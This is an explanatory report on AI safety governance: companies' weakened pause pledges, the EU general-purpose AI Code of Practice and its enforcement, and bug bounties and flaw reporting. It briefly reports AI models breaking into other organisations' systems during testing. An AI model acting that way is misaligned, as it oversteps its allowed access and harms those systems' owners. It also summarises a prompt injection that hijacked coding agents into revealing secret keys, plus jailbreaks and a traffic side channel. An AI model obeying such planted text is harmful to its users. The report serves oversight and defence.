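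The Future of Life Institute checked seven of the signatories again in June 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, so the codes it signs are a poor guide to what it publishes.

### What happened when the promises became costly

METR found that safety frameworks typically set conditions for halting development and deployment. These conditions don't constrain a company until one of its models comes near the threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, models in the first half of 2026 crossed thresholds past which companies themselves judged release too consequential without strong restrictions.

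For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the institute lists as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are best read as informed opinion. Reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh each piece of evidence, and their individual grades are confidential. The institute's own priorities also affect what the index measures. For example, one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. A company with good safety practices could still disagree with that call.

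The index's finding on broken promises is more reliable, since anyone can check it against successive versions of the frameworks. It found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. The table shows these changes and the outside checks in each framework, as the Future of Life Institute describes them.

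| Company | Framework examined | Change to the pause pledge | Outside check in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.2, April 2026 | Will consider a pause, depending partly on competitors | Third-party review of procedures about once a year |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | May adjust requirements in response to competitors | Security audits for models with "High" capability |
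| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Earlier pledge effectively void | None described |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Pledge weakened | None described |
| xAI | August 2025 | No change reported | None described |

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, it may consider how its risks and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve.

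Anthropic gave two main reasons. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Some of the strongest safeguards in the earlier policy may also be impossible for any company to achieve without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company might delay dangerous models very little and would leave that company with less influence over how others build them. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, so their existence can't explain the reversal. Its better argument is that governments have acted more slowly than it had hoped, so few other companies were under pressure to match its promise. Even so, a unilateral promise is valuable because it applies when others do not follow, and Anthropic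 removed it for those cases.

OpenAI's version is narrower as written. The company may adjust its safeguards in light of risks that other developers have already created, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other developers. OpenAI makes these judgements itself. Under the framework, its leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee can reverse leadership's decision.

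Conditions like these are more dangerous when several companies adopt them. If each developer relaxes its safeguards because another has, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards without any one making a large first move. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all voiced support for the option of slowing down or pausing. But they would do either only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms, and they have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ends.

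### Telling an update from a retreat

Companies have good reason to revise their frameworks, because researchers keep finding new risks and better ways to measure old ones. A company that never updated its 2023 policy would be testing its current models only for the risks that policy covered. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The Seoul signatories expected such changes, and their text allows approaches to "evolve" with the science, as long as companies publish the changes and their reasons.

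This clause is also broad enough to cover changes that weaken a commitment. It applies to every paragraph of the commitments, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. A company could argue that it may soften even that promise if it explains itself in public. A critic could reply that the text allows new ways of managing severe risks, and that going ahead despite a risk the company once called intolerable is not managing it. The signatories did not name anyone to settle the question.

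The company's stated reason is a useful place to start. Suppose Larkfield had promised to withdraw its hiring model whenever the ratio between age groups fell below 0.8. Switching to a statistical test that works better for small groups of applicants would be an update, even if some models that failed before now passed. Keeping the ratio but promising to withdraw the model only when competitors' models were fairer would be a retreat, because Larkfield would have learned nothing new about the harm to older applicants. A change in what competitors do may be a sound business reason to weaken a promise, and sometimes a sound safety reason, but it is not evidence that a model is less dangerous.

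The wording of the consequence matters as much as the threshold. A company can keep a threshold the same but change "will pause" to "will consider pausing", and a reader who checks only the numbers would miss it. The timing of a change is also informative, though it proves little by itself. A company that raises a threshold shortly before a model is due to cross it should have to produce stronger evidence than one that raises it a year earlier.

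Readers need the old versions to make these comparisons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. Companies revise so often that a summary of changes in each new version would help, provided it included removals. Tracking changes matters more under state laws that require large developers to follow their published frameworks, because a company can avoid a breach by rewriting the framework first.

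Anthropic's current policy includes the yearly third-party review, which the Future of Life Institute counts as an improvement on the company's previous commitments. The reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. The revision that added the review also weakened those procedures, which no longer commit the company to pausing on its own.

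## The EU Code of Practice: a voluntary code with a law behind it

The companies that signed at Seoul could miss the deadline for a safety framework, or weaken one later, without answering to any authority. In the EU they now answer to the AI Office under the AI Act, which has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting over nine months, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

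### How the code fits into the law

Article 53 of the Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to most open-source models.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Act, a model is presumed to fall in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

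The code has three chapters. According to the European Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters offer every provider a way to show compliance with Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55, so it concerns only a small number of companies.

Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, only compliance with a harmonised standard, not a code, gives providers a presumption of conformity. Recital 117, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes the same distinction. Some legal summaries therefore overstate the benefit of signing. A Lexis+ note on the first draft, for example, said that following a code gives providers a "presumption of conformity" until formal standards are in place.

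The Commission could therefore accept that a signatory had followed the code and still find that it had breached Article 55. Signing does have a smaller legal benefit, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The Article 95 codes of conduct are separate from the Code of Practice, despite the similar name, and are for systems outside the high-risk class. A company that breaks one goes back on its own promise but does not breach a duty under the Act. Neither kind of code covers Larkfield's hiring model, because it counts as high-risk and is not a general-purpose model.

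### The framework

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full the ten commitments in that chapter of the code. The first is to write a safety framework, as in the Seoul commitments, but the code is much more specific about what the framework should contain.

For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the company's current model has not reached. The framework describes the safeguards that each tier would require and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

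Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Discrimination is not among them. It appears in a longer list of examples that signatories consult when they look for other systemic risks, and the chapter names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of such risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and even a less advanced model can rank older applicants lower. A signatory could therefore probably leave ordinary bias out of its framework. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act may do more for bias testing. It extends the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to providers of AI models in general, so that they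 can find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

Signatories can revise their frameworks, but each new version needs a changelog that describes how and why it changed. At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether their framework is still adequate and record any times they did not follow it. A developer that replaced "will pause" with "will consider pausing" would therefore have to explain the change to an authority. The code does not forbid such a change, but it requires the framework to remain "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office some basis for objecting.

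In the chapter's version of the pause pledge, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Read literally, this is firmer than the pledges several signatories now make in their own frameworks. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them and include a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail.

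### The report to the AI Office

Before releasing a model, a signatory assesses it in full and writes a Safety and Security Model Report. The Safety and Security chapter requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the signatory decided to release the model. The report also includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describes how the signatory ran and scored each test.

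The company must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. This is useful because the raw output can show a reader whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because of a software fault. Public system cards seldom give enough detail to tell the difference.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report with the justification. The code has no approval step, so a model can go on sale before any official has read the report.

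Signatories update the report when something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or a change in what the model can do. For their most capable models, they send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model qualifies as no riskier than one already assessed.

The public receives much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

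### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

The chapter requires evaluations by independent outside evaluators in addition to the company's own tests. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially or operationally and the company does not control its conclusions. Evaluators also need relevant expertise, sound information security and, if they will see confidential material, an agreement to protect it.

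The access goes well beyond what an ordinary user has. Where appropriate, it includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and the model's chain of thought (the text it generates while working towards an answer). The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. This would be a real change for a company that tests a new model in a week, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o.

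A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been accepted. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios, and the company must know of no other difference that would make it riskier. This exception makes sense for a small, cheap version of a model that has gone through the whole process. But it is more generous than that, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to consider the older model's risks unacceptable.

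The other exception applies when a company searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The chapter gives a 20-business-day public call as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk, and explain itself in the Model Report. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, so this exception could matter a good deal.

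The chapter does not require an independent audit, in which someone outside the company checks whether the company followed its framework and states a conclusion. The evaluators measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The chapter does call for independent security reviews where "internal expertise is inadequate", and for external assurance of risk management "as appropriate".

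Companies have had trouble knowing what such phrases require. In October 2026 the European Commission's publications office released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of the commitment on who is responsible for risk inside a company. The study found that the measure assigning responsibilities, including risk assurance, most needed clarification, and it offered providers a detailed checklist for that measure.

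### Findings from outsiders after release

The White House and G7 codes encouraged outsiders to report flaws but did not protect those who did. The EU chapter contains a safe harbour. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and must not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing what they find.

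The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

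The clause's main limit is that a signatory publishes the criteria and selects the evaluators, so a student who discovers a dangerous jailbreak at home has no protection under it. The access concerns systemic risks, which excludes most complaints about bias, and does not extend to "similarly safe or safer" models.

For everyone else, the chapter mentions anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties, but as examples of monitoring methods that signatories should take into account. It is firmer on security, where companies must have secure channels through which third parties can report problems. It sets no deadline for answering a report or fixing a flaw. (The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, deals with exploited vulnerabilities in digital products.)

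### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay but gives no specific deadline. The Safety and Security chapter of the code sets one, in days, for each type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
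| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The model's involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This would ordinarily reward a company for not looking for incidents, but signatories also promise to search for them in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

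The last row brings bias into the chapter, though bias is not on the list of compulsory risks. If Larkfield had built its product on a signatory's model, and the shortlists broke EU law against age discrimination, the signatory might have to report within 15 days of learning that its model had contributed to the breach. The AI Office probably would not want a report about every unlawful shortlist, but the chapter does not specify how large an infringement must be to require a report.

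An invented case shows how the periods add up. On Monday 1 March 2027 an attacker uses a model made by Halden, a signatory, to break into a hospital's network and copy patient records. Halden reads about the attack that week but has no reason to think its model was involved.

1. **10 March.** Halden's staff find logs suggesting that the attacker used the model. The five-day period starts.
2. **15 March.** Halden files its initial report. It gives the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved and the material that shows its involvement, Halden's response, and any steps it recommends to the authorities. Halden notes what it doesn't yet know.
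3. **12 April and 10 May.** The incident is still unresolved, so Halden sends updates at least every four weeks.
4. **20 May.** Halden has blocked the method the attacker used and reassessed the risk. The incident now counts as resolved, and a 60-day period starts.
5. **19 July.** The final report is due. It must include an analysis of the root cause, covering the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed.

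The AI Office would have heard about the attack two weeks after it happened and received the full explanation after 20 weeks. If the attack had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the running of critical infrastructure, the initial report would have been due on 12 March. The final deadline is flexible because it depends on when the company finishes its corrective measures.

None of these steps informs the public. The Act requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, and the chapter says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Both rules should make companies more willing to report, but patients at the hospital would have to learn about the model's role from someone else. A signatory does not have to report near misses separately, but it includes them in an incident report if they form a pattern connected with the incident. Near misses can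 also oblige a signatory to review its framework or Model Report.

### Who signed and who refused

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and several small European firms. The large Chinese developers were not on it. Some companies signed with reservations. Google, for example, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

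xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It supported that part but called the copyright provisions an overreach, and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. Its signature therefore does nothing to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta has its own safety framework, so its refusal concerned this code and the supervision that comes with it.

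A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by Articles 53 and 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", as myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* quotes the law. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they work.

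A developer that refuses to sign the code avoids its specific promises. It must report incidents without undue delay, but not within a fixed number of days. It is also not bound by the promises not to punish outside evaluators and to limit how long it can delay their publications. The AI Office could treat the code as a guide to what "adequate" means, but the developer could contest that.

### Enforcement since August 2026

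The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Detailed rules on evaluations and fining procedures followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

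The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The date is consistent with a Euractiv report of 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that requests had gone out that week.

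Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. These questions closely follow the commitments in the code. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

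In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or formal investigation under these rules. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). One obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers what happened in these tests.

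In the summer of 2026, the AI Office opened three channels through which outsiders can report problems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Any person or organisation can use the complaint tool to report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's authority. People who work with AI providers have a confidential whistleblower tool. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider, for example about inadequate documentation. Larkfield could use this last channel if its supplier refused to explain how the underlying model behaved.

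The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked for a whistleblower channel in July 2025, and the Commission followed their advice. They also wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, but in June 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 a month later. McNeil (2026), in the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, wrote of "an additional 38 people". These are probably different counts of much the same group, although "additional" suggests new posts.

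Criticism has continued since enforcement began. Eight think tanks signed an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported complaints in October about the pace and resources of enforcement.

### Is the code too demanding or too trusting?

Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act has some basis in the text. Article 55 does not mention a two-day deadline, and it requires providers to evaluate their models but does not say that outsiders must take part. However, a company can decline the code, as Meta did, and propose its own way of meeting the Act's looser requirements. Meta's other complaint, about legal uncertainty, is a weaker reason to decline the code, because a company that does so cannot know in advance whether the AI Office will accept its alternative.

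Cost is a better objection, especially for smaller companies. The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic risk duties. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. A start-up could then face requirements designed for a company like Google. The code lets smaller companies write less detailed Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, but this only partly solves the problem. The chairs preferred that the Commission update the threshold or give providers a quick way to show that the duties should not apply to their model.

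Critics on the other side object that the code lets providers judge themselves. A signatory sets its own risk tiers, decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, and decides whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to skip outside evaluation. A company under commercial pressure could make each judgement slightly in its own favour and still produce all the required documents.

The best reply is that the AI Office sees the company's reasoning. Under the White House and Seoul commitments, a company could keep its evidence to itself. Under the Code, it must hand over its justification, test results and samples, with no redactions except those national security law requires. If the Commission doubts this evidence, it can evaluate the model itself. Knowing that an expert may check its work gives a company a reason to be careful, even if no check takes place.

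That reply depends on the AI Office's capacity to read what it receives. If fifteen providers each sent an updated report every six months, the office would receive 30 long technical reports a year, plus any for new models, revised frameworks and incidents. A unit of 36 to 40 people could probably read them all, but it would struggle to repeat many of the tests. It also has to compete for specialists with the companies it supervises. The chairs pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly.

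Both criticisms can be right. Signatories to the chapter must produce a great deal of documentation, and the company that wants to sell a model still decides whether to release it. The AI Office can overrule that decision but has not yet done so publicly. Companies would learn far more about what counts as an acceptable risk from a first completed case than from the code.

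## Reports of flaws from outside researchers

The safe harbour in the EU code protects only evaluators whom a signatory has selected. Anyone else who finds a flaw depends on the developer's own reporting channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Among companies that build models, only 8% had no channel. A channel's usefulness also depends on how the company handles reports, which the White House signatories' 34% score for third-party reporting did not cover.

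### One flaw in 28 models

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or described a privacy flaw in chatbots from many companies. Encryption hides the words of a conversation, but someone watching the network can still see the size and timing of the data packets and can often infer the topic from them. The researchers tested 28 models with questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations on that topic without flagging any others, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned it.

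Researchers can get into trouble for testing like this before they find anything to report. McDonald and Bar Or sent up to 21,716 queries to each model, which a company could mistake for abuse. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", and a cautious researcher might take that to rule out most testing. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws, but in only 18% of the others.

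Safe harbours also have limits. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it alone decides who qualifies. Such promises mainly protect researchers against anti-hacking laws. In July 2026 a US judge ordered a security firm to take down its published research on an iPhone flaw, after another company sued over trade secrets and breach of contract. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research policy, existing safe harbours don't cover such claims. The British government has proposed a defence in criminal law, but it would protect only about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals. Those professionals would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming it.

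Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels for reporting flaws. The 12 reporting systems they compared required between four and about 20 fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures. Expert Insights' *Snoopers Could Guess What You Ask ChatGPT About By Monitoring API Traffic* quotes the researchers as saying that some other providers declined to, and that several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. Providers that did not reply to Microsoft employees would probably not reply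 to a student working alone either.

Companies that do reply still have to triage the report, deciding how serious it is and who should deal with it, and the results can be uneven. The researcher Aonan Guan found that text planted in a software project could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub (which Microsoft owns) and make them reveal secret keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that Anthropic rated the flaw as critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. GitHub first dismissed it as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google did not disclose what it paid.

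AI developers have no common scale for jailbreaks like the one the security industry uses for ordinary software flaws. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and imposed export controls on that model and a related one, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government did lift the controls after 18 days. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. The draft covers only jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, so it would not help rate other flaws, such as biased answers.

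Repairs to AI systems are often incomplete. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against the privacy flaw, and each made the attack less effective without stopping it. One of the defences can triple network traffic. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. A company and a researcher can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a flaw has been fixed.

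The person who finds a flaw usually has to tell other affected developers. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Anthropic's policy lets researchers report "similar vulnerabilities" to other companies, but asks them not to reveal a flaw's existence to any third party until Anthropic gives written permission. A researcher whose technique works on two companies' products may struggle to honour that request and still warn the second company promptly.

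The last stage is publication. McDonald and Bar Or withheld their full results until November 2025, which gave companies about five months to respond and meant that those that ignored the report could not delay it forever. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the wait for written confirmation has no time limit. (For the evaluators it protects, the EU code normally allows a delay of no more than 30 business days.)

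In Guan's case, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in the standard public catalogue of security flaws. Scanning tools rely on CVEs, so customers with older versions may never learn that they are exposed. Practice may be improving, since Anthropic assigned a CVE after several patches when researchers reported a related problem in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026).

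### What the leading programmes accept

The large developers now separate security flaws from bad model behaviour, and they pay for reports of bad behaviour only in narrow cases. Anthropic's public programme, under a policy dated May 2026, covers its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of prompts) if they reveal detailed information about biological threats.

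In March, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as an agent that an attacker can trick into leaking a user's data (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI runs a private programme for those that defeat its biological safeguards (OpenAI, 2026).

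Google's AI bug bounty programme excludes prompt injections (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports a higher maximum, probably because the $20,000 figure excludes bonuses.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Conditions |
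|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public | Security flaws in infrastructure and code | Not given in the policy | Safe harbour; acknowledgement within three business days |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Hijacking must work at least half the time |
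| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | $30,000 | Users report content problems inside the product |

None of these programmes lists bias among the flaws it pays for. Anthropic would class it as an issue with model content, and Google would have researchers report it through the product's feedback tool. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories, but only if it leads directly to user harm and the researcher can identify "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

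Under the non-disclosure agreements, members of Anthropic's model safety programme may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A member whose technique also worked on a competitor's model could not warn the competitor without asking Anthropic first. Secrecy is easier to justify for biological threats than for most flaws, but letting members tell other affected developers in confidence would be safer.

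Piao and colleagues found the same division across the industry. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Nine policies accepted reports of improper access to data, and none excluded them. Three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them, while ten accepted reports of harmful or insecure output and twelve excluded them. The researchers' 17 named types of flaw did not include bias, although some companies had begun to set prices for reports of issues such as bias in 2024.

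Low pay does not seem to be the main obstacle to reporting the AI flaws that companies accept. Of 33 programmes that publish their rewards for these flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Policies that mention AI were also more likely than other policies to include a commitment on response times (65% against 31%). But companies can cut rewards at any time. In July 2026 GitHub reduced its payment for critical flaws to a fixed $10,000, from a range that started at $20,000, and moved its top rewards to an invitation-only tier, according to *Policy Pulse*.

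Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid. These are fair reasons not to offer a bounty for each jailbreak, but weaker reasons for not telling the public how many reports arrive and what happens to them. Google did pay Guan for a prompt injection, probably because it exposed a secret key rather than just producing objectionable text.

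### Why bias fits badly

A typical security report identifies a defect, demonstrates it and lets the company confirm the repair. Each step is harder when the defect is bias. Suppose a researcher reports the age gap in Larkfield's hiring model, which shortlists 30% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones. The cause could lie in Larkfield's training data, its instructions to the model, or the model it bought from a supplier, rather than in a single faulty line of code. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that outsiders often can't determine such causes, especially in closed systems. That makes it hard to propose the discrete remedy OpenAI asks for.

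The evidence is also statistical. If the researcher submits 20 CVs from each age group, the model might shortlist six younger applicants and four older ones, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With 500 from each group, the expected result is 150 against 90, which would almost never happen by chance. A triage team that asks for one reproducible example would miss the problem, because no single rejection shows that age was the reason. OpenAI's 50% rule suits attacks that either work or fail, but it is unclear how it would apply to a gap of 12 percentage points.

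Google's argument about users' own sessions does not apply here either, because the people Larkfield's model harms are job applicants, who may never use it or know that it exists.

To fix the flaw, Larkfield might retrain the model and raise the rate for older applicants to 24%. That would exactly meet the four-fifths criterion, but older applicants would still do worse than younger ones. The change could also open a gap between other groups, and a later update could undo it. Someone has to choose a number at which the report counts as resolved. Bias audits start from a stated measure of this kind, which bug bounties usually lack.

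A few organisations have run bounties specifically for bias. Longpre and colleagues cite one that Twitter ran on its picture-cropping algorithm and another by the group Queer in AI on harms to queer people. Entrants in Twitter's contest knew what they were testing because the algorithm had a single narrow task, unlike a general-purpose chatbot.

An exercise at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference offers a better model for broad systems. Participants received documents stating what the model was for and what was in scope. They had to submit statistically valid evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes between them and the organisers. A developer could run a bias bounty similarly, by publishing the measure of fairness first and letting someone else decide contested cases. It would cost more than an ordinary bounty because the researchers and judges would both have to do statistical work.

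### One form for many recipients

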